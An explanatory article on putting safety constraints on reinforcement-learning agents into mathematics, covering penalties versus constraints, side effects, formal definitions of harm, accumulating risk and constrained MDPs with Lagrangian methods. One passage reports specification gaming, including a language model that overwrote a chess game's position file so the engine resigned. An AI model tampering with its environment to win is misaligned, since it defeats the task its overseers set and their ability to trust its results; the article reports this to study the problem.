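# Putting safety constraints on learning agents into mathematics

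## What is a safety constraint on a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent's designers attach to what happens. It seldom covers everything they care about, and an agent can do a lot of damage that the reward doesn't measure. One remedy is a safety constraint, a condition that the agent's behaviour must meet however much reward breaking it would bring. To train an agent under such a condition, or to check afterwards whether the agent met it, engineers have to write it in the same mathematical language as the reward.

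### A robot, a box and a vase

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box from the kitchen to the study. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. The agent picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses the observation to pick its next action. In the simplest version, the observation reveals the whole situation, called the state. Here the state consists of where the robot is, whether it still holds the box, and which objects in the house are intact. An action is a single move, such as a step into the hall. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

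The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from there under a given policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards.

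Delivering the box earns a reward of 10, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The route through the hall takes three moves, and on the second the robot knocks a vase off its stand. The route through the dining room takes four moves and breaks nothing. In the kitchen, the Q-value of stepping into the hall is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and that of stepping into the dining room is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that has learned its task perfectly therefore breaks the vase to save one move. Trained agents do behave like this. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that agents trained without constraints earned high returns but violated the safety requirements in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that records safety costs separately from reward.

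### Reward, penalty and constraint

The designer has three ways to protect the vase. One is to give the move that breaks it a reward of −1. The return from the hall route is then 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2, which is less than the 7.29 from the dining room route, so the robot goes through the dining room.

Another way is to leave the task reward r alone, record damage in a separate number c (1 on a move that breaks the vase, 0 on any other) and train the robot on r − βc. The term βc is called a penalty, and β is its weight. With β = 1, the returns are the same as before, and so is the robot's behavior. Recording damage separately helps only the designer, who can see the weight, adjust it and reuse the damage term for another chore. Either way, breaking the vase subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, and here that amount must exceed 0.9 for the robot to avoid breaking it. If the owner later raises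 the reward for delivery to 100, the hall route returns 81 − 0.9 = 80.1 against 72.9 for the dining room, and the robot breaks the vase again.

A constraint limits which policies the robot may follow, instead of subtracting damage from the return. The robot must follow the policy with the highest return among those under which the vase never breaks. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) writes such a requirement as maximising expected return subject to the probability that the cost is ever above zero being zero. The robot therefore goes through the dining room whether the reward for delivery is 10, 100 or a million.

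For a single vase that is certain to fall, a safety constraint differs little from a very large penalty, since every weight above 0.9 produces the right route. But the weight needed depends on facts the designer may not have. If the stand were sturdier, and the vase fell on only one trip in a hundred, the weight would have to exceed 90.

The difference is clearer when the owner tolerates a little damage, say one broken vase in ten deliveries. The best policy within that limit uses the hall at random one time in ten, but no weight leads the robot to that policy. With a weight below 0.9 the robot always takes the hall, and above 0.9 it never does. At exactly 0.9 all mixtures of the two routes return 7.29, so the training signal doesn't favor using the hall one time in ten over any other mixture. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) analyzes a two-state process with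 the same feature and concludes that even the best possible weights cannot in general merge the task and the constraint into one reward.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found the same failure outside reinforcement learning. In their smallest example, the task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. Whatever weight the penalty on sin x has, the minimum lies at one end of the interval. The solution therefore either ignores the limit or stays far inside it and leaves cos x much larger than necessary, while the correct answer lies in between. In a more practical case, it took seven full training runs with different weights to get a neural network with at least half its parameters at zero, but not many more, where a constrained method can do it in one. They say this happens because a weight sets a rate of exchange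 between two quantities, whereas the requirement sets a level for one of them. An outsider can also check a stated level, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. For a soft preference, or one aim among several, they think a penalty is often the better tool.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves the general theorem behind these examples, which is that a task with several reward signals reduces to a task with one only if it amounts to a weighted sum of the signals. "Maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold" therefore does not reduce to a single reward, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none does. The theorem assumes that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen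 policy come out best, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, which is why a penalty of 1 was enough for the vase. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

The result bears on the reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it outright. Safety constraints are an obvious place to look for goals that do not satisfy these conditions.

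### Why not forbid all irreversible change?

A constraint that protects one vase does not protect the mirror next to it. A rule against all irreversible actions would protect both, along with everything else in the house, but it would also forbid actions that some tasks require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show this with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, an agent has to get from A to B and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a rule that the starting state must always remain reachable forbids both, and the agent could never make an omelette, no matter how high the reward. Only breaking the eggs is necessary, because the agent can get to B without breaking the vase.

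Krakovna and her co-authors conclude that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general guard against side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not call for. They prefer a weighted penalty on impact. If each irreversible breakage carries a penalty of 1 and a finished omelette earns a reward of 10, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the small gain from the shortcut through the hall, while the penalty of 3 for breaking three eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette. The robot makes the right choice in both cases, but only because the rewards happen to be the right size. The same trade-off that lets it break eggs would also let it break the vase if a delivery were urgent enough.

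The rule about irreversible change is also awkward because it depends on whether the robot could still return to its starting state, which a reward for what the robot actually does may not capture. Skalse and Abate class the instruction to always remain able to return to the start as a "modal" task, and prove that such tasks typically have no equivalent ordinary reward.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

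These questions became a research programme in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which listed avoiding negative side effects among five practical problems about accidents. Their example was a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. A designer can always add a penalty for knocking over the vase, they wrote, but the robot could damage many other things, from electrical sockets to the walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. They suspected a link with the frame problem, an old difficulty in describing what an action leaves unchanged. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. The designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".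 Since knocking over furniture is bad for almost any task, they thought the problem worth attacking in general. They suggested, among other things, penalising change, learning such a penalty across many tasks, and limiting how much influence an agent can acquire. The main approaches today are budgets for expected cost, rules in logic that a shield enforces by blocking or replacing actions, proofs against a formal model of the world, penalties for impact, and constraints that agents learn from people.

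### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Amodei and colleagues treat side effects and unsafe exploration separately because they have different causes. Side effects come from a wrong objective. Even with perfect learning and unlimited data, the household robot would still go through the hall, because the original reward has no term for the vase. Unsafe exploration comes from the learning process. An agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet understand, and common methods choose some of them at random. Even if breaking the vase gave a reward of −1,000, a robot with no prior knowledge might have to break one to learn that. The 2016 paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

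An agent can be safe during training but unsafe afterward, or the reverse. For example, a robot that trains only in simulation breaks no real vases while it learns, but it may break one on its first day in a house.

A safety guarantee must therefore state the period it covers. Kushwaha and colleagues define the aim of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during both training and deployment, but many results cover less. Wagner and colleagues consider only the final trained policy, and assume that any violations during training happen in a simulator or some other controlled setting. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a theorem that also covers training. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs in its main exploration stage satisfies the constraint, and so does the policy it returns. For the estimation phase before that stage, the theorem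 only bounds the total violation.

### Stating a constraint and enforcing it

"The vase never breaks" is a statement that doesn't specify how to make it true. Kushwaha and colleagues list several forms such statements can take. A constraint may have to hold at every step, like a limit on the force in a robot's arm. It may cap the probability of ever reaching a failure state, or the expected total of some cost. It may also be a formula in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time, such as "always avoid region X unless Y happens". The strictest form can't always be satisfied. If every route to the study carries some small risk to the vase, no policy that delivers the box can guarantee that the vase never breaks, and the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

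Designers choose separately how to enforce the limit. They can build it into training, so that the robot learns a policy that satisfies it. They can check a proposed plan against the rules before the robot carries it out. Or they can put a filter between the policy and the motors that stops each unsafe action, whatever the robot has learned. Kushwaha and colleagues report that designers often use external mechanisms like this filter for limits that must hold at every step, because such limits are hard to ensure through learning.

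A strictly stated constraint can also be weakly enforced. A common training method turns the constraint back into a penalty and lets the algorithm adjust its weight during training. Wagner and colleagues observe that when the limit is zero violations, this often yields unsafe policies if the penalties are small and overcautious policies that fail at the task if they are large. Their own method enforces the limit more strictly, but not completely. They prove that an idealised version brings the expected cost to zero in any finite MDP where a zero-cost policy exists. For the version that a computer can run, the corresponding guarantee is that a sufficiently small step in the computed direction lowers the cost, provided the gradient is nonzero.

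## Why is it hard to state what an agent must not do?

Every enforcement method needs a rule. "The vase never breaks" is easy to write, because it concerns one object and everyone agrees on what "broken" means. A rule that the robot must do no harm at all is much harder to write, because the list of things to protect has no end and "harm" has no agreed definition. The robot also seldom knows for certain what an action will do, and if it searches hard for reward, it will tend to find whatever the rule leaves out.

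### A list with no end

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could work out their consequences. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Looking up a number in a telephone book does not make anyone's telephone disappear, but a program cannot infer this unless someone states it. With n actions and m facts about the world, they might have needed m × n such statements, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A household robot with 50 actions and 1,000 objects, each described by one fact, would need up to 50,000 of them.

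Logicians later shortened the list by assuming that a fact persists unless some action is known to change it. This helps a robot predict that its route through the hall will break the vase and leave the piano alone, but it doesn't help the designer specify which changes matter. A similar shortcut for constraints would forbid every change the designer hasn't explicitly permitted. But the robot also wears down the carpet, uses electricity and moves the air, so the designer would need an endless list of permissions.

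The difficulty is clearer if we split the full reward into two parts, r = r_task + r_env. The task part covers the job, such as getting the box to the study. The environment part covers everything else people care about where the robot works. Designers choose the task, so they can describe it before deploying the robot. They can't foresee the environment part because it varies from house to house, depending on whether there is, say, a vase in the hall or a sleeping baby.

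Economists and lawyers have long worked with a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and people can rarely write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties did not mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People cannot think of everything, and each extra contract clause or reward term takes effort to design. Courts cannot verify some facts, just as designers have no known way to teach an agent to pursue some rewards. Sometimes it is wise to leave a gap and renegotiate when more is known, as designers do when they plan to revise a reward after a trial.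 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A removal firm's contract may not mention vases, but a mover who smashes one can expect to pay for it. A robot that learns only from a reward for delivery can't draw on law and custom in this way, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build systems that can. Their comparison explains why gaps are normal but doesn't prove that they are inevitable. In a small closed setting, such as a fenced-off warehouse, a designer might be able to list everything that matters.

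### Two definitions of harm

A designer could try to replace the list with a single rule that captures what its entries have in common: the robot must not cause harm. The designer would then have to define harm in a way that a computer can evaluate.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a widely accepted philosophical account in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Because the survival rates are equal, a reward for survival is the same on average for both treatments. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own, so it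 gives each patient a 10% chance of dying when she would otherwise have lived.

To calculate harm in general, Richens and colleagues compare the person's utility U, a number for how good an outcome is for her, with the utility she would have had under a default action ā, which here is no treatment:

h = E[ max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)) ]

Here a is the action taken, y is its outcome, and y\* is the outcome that would have followed the default action. E is the average over what y\* might have been, given what actually happened. Because of the max, cases in which the person gained do not cancel cases in which she lost. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), but treatment 1 has the lower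 expected harm. An agent that maximises U − λh, with any positive weight λ, therefore chooses treatment 1.

The designer could get the same choice from an ordinary reward by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. But that reward depends only on what the agent did and what happened, while harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues prove that every objective based only on actions and outcomes fails in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. In that environment, an agent following the objective can choose one action when another is less harmful and at least as good for the person. The theorem requires only mild assumptions about what the person values, but it doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

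Philosophers often test definitions of harm with an example in which Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so by a simple comparison of outcomes Alice harmed him, when she merely failed to benefit him. A definition can avoid this by measuring harm against a default action. If the default is to give nothing, Alice does zero harm by keeping the clubs. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him.

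*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. If the default is the utility of having no golf clubs, someone who receives none is not below it and has not been harmed.

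Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion of cause than "it would not have happened otherwise". Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so under a simple comparison it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues consider a thief who robs a victim just before another thief would have. They leave the second thief's reaction out of the comparison, so the first thief counts as having harmed the victim.

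The two groups disagree about a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that gives the patient a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default action, the calculated harm is zero because the doctor took that action, even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the right default here is no treatment, which makes the calculated harm greater than zero.

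In a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, an officer must decide whether to swim out to save a drowning soldier. If the officer goes, one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he stays on the bank, another will. The officer stays, and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the definition allows one to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as harm.

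Each definition gives the intuitive answer once someone has chosen a suitable default and decided which facts to hold fixed. Neither group offers a general rule for making these choices. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and Richens and colleagues leave it to the practitioner. The list of available actions can also change the verdict. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more. If the car could only steer or do nothing, steering harmed Bob but can be defended because the alternative was worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he would have swerved to safety, that defense fails.

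The same question arises when a cat pushes a vase off a shelf and a household robot doesn't catch it. Whether the robot's failure to catch it counts as harm depends on what the owner was entitled to expect. The designer would also have to supply a causal model of the house, which data alone can't provide because nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened instead.

### The argument that no specification can be complete

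Young (2025) uses information theory in *What is Harm?* to argue that nobody will ever specify harm completely. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about O, the true sorting of situations into harmful and harmless. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty knowing the specification I removes. Young's theorem is that if something outside the system determines what counts as harm, I(O; I) is less than H(O) for every specification.

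In the short proof sketch, the truth about harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so no specification is perfect. The first step is weak because a record can fully capture something external to it. A coin toss happens outside the notebook in which someone writes down the result, but the note captures all of the toss's one bit of entropy. Likewise, if a broken vase were the only possible harm in a house, the rule "the vase never breaks" would capture the whole truth about harm there, although the owner's values lie outside the rule. The first step therefore works only if we assume that some information about harm is always missing from the specification, which is almost the conclusion itself.

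Young also argues from the ambiguity of "harm", and measures the spread of meanings people give the word with a "semantic entropy" that is zero when everyone agrees. In one example, a medical system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even a perfect forecast of the outcomes would not settle which choice minimises harm. This ambiguity is a real obstacle, but it comes from disagreement about what to write down, and the theorem does not depend on it. Young only conjectures that ambiguity rules out guaranteed alignment, and accepts that critics could challenge the theorem's assumptions.

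If a specification leaves out some kind of harm, checking the agent against that specification more carefully will not reveal the harm. Whether anyone can prove that an agent follows its specification is a separate problem.

### Small risks that add up

Even if the designers agree on what harm is, the robot has to act without knowing whether its next step will cause any. Moral philosophers face the same problem with absolute rules, such as a ban on killing innocent people. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers an action that has a probability p of breaking such a rule. If any p above zero makes the action wrong, then almost everything is wrong, including driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of killing a pedestrian (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). If only certainty makes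 the action wrong, the rule hardly ever applies. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a ban on any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm.

Suppose a robot takes 100 actions in an afternoon, each with a 0.9% chance of causing harm. Every action is within the 1% limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 59.5%. Two actions are enough to take this chance above 1%, since 1 − 0.991² is about 1.8%. If the risks are not independent, the chance over all 100 actions could be anywhere from 0.9% to 90%. It is lowest if all the risks come from one hidden fault, so that either every action causes harm or none does, and highest if no two harms can occur together.

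*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) uses this kind of accumulation to argue against absolute moral rules. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop each of them only by shooting. The sniper's moral theory requires killing deliberate attackers to save their victims, but forbids killing an innocent person under any circumstances. Suppose each skier has a 0.9% chance of being innocent, and the theory permits shooting only when the risk of killing an innocent person is below 1%. The sniper may then shoot either skier alone, but may not shoot both, because the combined risk is about 1.8%.

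If the threshold applies to each shot separately, a sniper skilled enough to hit both skiers with one bullet is forbidden to do so, although using two bullets is allowed. Robot designers face the same problem when they decide what counts as one action. They could model carrying a tray upstairs as 100 small movements, each with a 0.9% risk, or as one action with a 59.5% risk. The robot moves the same way in both models but meets the 1% limit only in the first.

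Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, suggested applying the limit to each person's risk instead of the total risk. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 1% chance of being innocent and killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections. The first is that risks still accumulate when several actions endanger the same person. The second is that the rule permits exposing 1,000 people to a 0.9% risk each, with nine expected victims, but forbids exposing one person to a 1.1% risk.

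Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds and derives one. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would rather watch a match. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If you made no promise, both options have finite value, and the match has more. When the promise is at least 50% likely, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so it is the rational choice. Below 50%, this argument doesn't settle the choice. Tarsney admits that such a threshold looks far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. When risks accumulate across choices, Tarsney would still judge each choice separately, even if one bullet carries out two of them, so a robot built on that principle could take all 100 of its actions.

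Engineers can instead limit the total risk, much as a cost budget limits total expected damage. If a total risk of 1% is spread evenly over 100 actions, each action is allowed a risk of about 0.01%. Over a million actions, each is allowed about one in a hundred million, which is close to the zero tolerance that forbids nearly everything.

Another option is to give harm a very large but finite penalty and cap the value of the good that can be weighed against it. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000. As under an absolute rule, no number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. For the household robot, capping the reward for delivery would stop an urgent order from outweighing damage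 to the vase.

### What a determined search finds

A rule with a few gaps may be good enough for an agent that doesn't look for them. Suppose a robot has a million possible plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the rule excludes 999 of those. A robot that picks at random among the permitted plans will choose the remaining harmful one about one time in a million. A robot that picks the plan with the highest reward for speed will choose it every time if it is the quickest, which it may well be, because precautions take time.

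Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall an early case in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Language models that use tools can also find gaps outside the game. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told several models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Without any special training to do so, OpenAI's o1-preview overwrote the file that stored the position with one in which its own side was winning, and the engine resigned. The rules of chess cover which moves are legal, but not the editing of files. A ban on editing that file would still have left the engine's own program open to tampering.

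Hard optimisation can do harm even where the rules have no such loophole. Richens and colleagues studied the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole with a statistical model based on clinical trials, and measured harm relative to taking no drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the average improvement by 0.2% and halved the expected harm. A somewhat lower dose reduced the improvement by 2% and the harm by 90%. An agent that maximises improvement alone will choose the most effective dose, which causes ten times the expected harm of that lower dose in return for the last 2% of the improvement.

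## What does a limit on expected cost guarantee?

Suppose the designers have agreed on what counts as damage and can measure it. The most popular constraint then allows the agent to cause some damage, but no more than a fixed amount on average. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives the standard mathematical treatment. Its controller minimises one cost while keeping others below set limits, as when a network operator wants high throughput but has to keep delays short.

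In reinforcement learning, a constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a second number at each step, the cost c(s, a), and a budget d. The agent has to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows π. A designer who worries about several kinds of damage can give each its own cost and budget.

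### Two routes and one budget

A delivery robot can choose between two routes. On the fast route, it earns 10 per trip on average and crashes with probability 0.02. On the slow route, it earns 6 and never crashes. The owner accepts an average of at most 0.01 crashes per trip.

If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it earns 6 + 4p and crashes 0.02p times per trip on average. The budget therefore limits p to 0.5. The best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which earns an average of 8 and uses up the budget. If the owner forbade coin tosses, the robot would have to take the slow route every time and would earn 6, a quarter less.

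Altman proved that any finite constrained MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but this policy may have to randomise. For long-run average rewards and costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. An owner may still not want a robot that decides at random whether to risk a crash, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random choices are hard to explain and to account for. But ruling them out makes the mathematics harder. Deciding whether any policy without randomness satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, and such problems tend to become intractable as they grow.

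If the agent may choose actions at random and the model of the environment is known, a designer can compute the best policy within the limit by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the shares x(s, a) of (discounted) time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The delivery robot has only two, x_fast and x_slow, which add up to 1. Maximising 10x_fast + 6x_slow subject to 0.02x_fast ≤ 0.01 makes both shares one half.

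### Adjusting the weight during learning

A learning agent doesn't know the crash probability in advance, so it can't write down this program. Most algorithms use the Lagrangian method instead, which combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(d − J_c(π))

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight of zero or more. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, λ stays fixed. The term λd is then a constant, so the policy with the highest L is simply the one that earns the most under the reward r − λc, and any ordinary learning algorithm can look for it. In the second step, the algorithm measures the average cost of that policy and changes the weight:

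λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

The weight rises when the agent has gone over budget and falls when it has stayed under. The step size η determines how fast the weight changes.

For the delivery robot, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.02λ and the slow one 6, so they are equal at λ = 200. The robot always takes the fast route when λ is below 200 and the slow one when λ is above it. At exactly 200, every mixture of the two routes is worth the same, so no fixed weight makes the robot choose the right mixture. The same is true of the vase that may break once in ten deliveries.

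An adjustable weight does better, but only on average. Suppose that η is 1,000 and the weight has risen to 195. The robot takes the fast route, crashes at a rate of 0.02, and is 0.01 over budget, so the weight rises by 10 to 205. The robot then takes the slow route and is 0.01 under budget, so the weight falls back to 195. The two policies alternate for as long as training continues. Averaged over all rounds, the robot earns 8 and crashes at a rate of 0.01, although neither policy does so by itself.

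The number 200 is still useful to the owner. For a budget d of up to 0.02, the best achievable return is 6 + 200d, so raising the budget by 0.001 adds 0.2 to the return. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier, here 200, as the price of violating a constraint.

### The zero duality gap

The Lagrangian method relies on a theorem about upper bounds. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given weight λ. If a policy is within the budget, d − J_c(π) is zero or more, so the extra term in L can't reduce its value below the policy's return. Therefore g(λ) is never lower than the best return within the budget. For the robot, g(λ) is the larger of 10 − 0.01λ (fast) and 6 + 0.01λ (slow). This upper bound is 10 at λ = 0 and 9 at λ = 100, and it reaches its minimum of 8 at λ = 200 before rising again. The best policy within the budget also has a return of 8, so the duality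 gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the optimum, is zero.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero in every constrained MDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The result isn't obvious, because non-convex problems usually have a gap, and the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof instead uses the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. For any mixture of two policies' shares, there is a third policy with exactly those shares, so its reward and cost are the same mixture of theirs. If one budget allows a return of 6 and another a return of 10, the budget halfway between them must therefore allow at least 8. This means that the curve of best return against budget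 never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which is enough to make the gap zero.

In practice the policy is a neural network, which can't represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can come within ε of any policy, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They also concede that most networks in use don't meet this assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its spread. For example, a bell curve over steering angles can't put half its weight on a left turn and half on a right turn with nothing in between.

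They tried the method on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap shrank to almost zero when they computed the best policy exactly for each weight, and shrank more slowly when they took a single approximate learning step per weight. In both cases the agent learned to take the longer, safe bridge. It did not learn to do so when the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid as a single place.

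The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. If the designer knows only a range for them and wants the constraint to hold throughout that range, the gap can be above zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is zero only when the range narrows to a single value.

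Even when the gap is exactly zero, the designer learns only that the best return is 8, not which policy earns it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that stopping a Lagrangian method after any particular round can therefore leave the agent with a policy that breaks the constraint or wastes reward. For the delivery robot, every round produces such a policy.

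Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weight λ after training. The agent learns in advance how to act for every value of λ, and takes the current value as an extra input while running. The weight then records how far the agent has exceeded the cost limit. They prove that over a long enough run the average cost satisfies the constraint with probability one, and that a small enough η brings the average reward arbitrarily close to the optimum. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Another option is to choose at random among all the policies from training, but with neural networks this requires storing every policy.

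*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests a third option, changing the policy much more slowly than the weight. Most published algorithms do the reverse. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, the usual approach left the policy swinging between its extremes, while the suggested approach settled on the correct mixture of actions, though slowly and with some oscillation.

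### What an average permits

A policy that exactly meets its limit can still do things the owner would not accept. Over 10,000 trips the delivery robot will crash about 100 times, and the limit allows all of those crashes. The risk is also uneven. Anyone standing on the fast route faces a 2% chance of a crash when the robot takes it, twice the limit, but the slow trips bring the average down to 1%.

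Safe trips in one place can also offset dangerous ones in another. If half of all deliveries took place in an empty building where crashes were impossible, the robot could take the fast route on all the rest and still average 0.01. How often it starts in one place therefore affects what it may do in another. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy can even violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Constraints on each run, rather than on the average over runs, don't have this defect.

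A small harm that is certain can also have the same expected cost as a huge one that is rare. Suppose one robot scuffs the paint on every trip, at a cost of 1. Another does no damage on 9,999 trips out of 10,000 but starts a fire on the other, at a cost of 10,000. Both robots have an expected cost of 1 per trip.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects the alternatives researchers have used. The table below leaves out discounting and adds a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst trips. C is the total cost of a trip, Σ cₜ, and U is the set of unsafe states, which here contains only "the house is on fire".

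| Limit on | Formula | Allows the scuffs? | Allows the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 1 | yes | yes |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 1 for every t | yes | yes |
| Expected time in unsafe states | E[ number of steps with sₜ ∈ U ] ≤ 0.001 | yes | yes |
| Chance of ever being unsafe | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ 0.001 | yes | yes |
| Average of the worst 1% of trips | CVaR₀.₀₁(C) ≤ 10 | yes | no |
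| Total cost, almost surely | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | yes | no |
| Cost at each step, almost surely | P(cₜ ≤ 1) = 1 for every t | yes | no |

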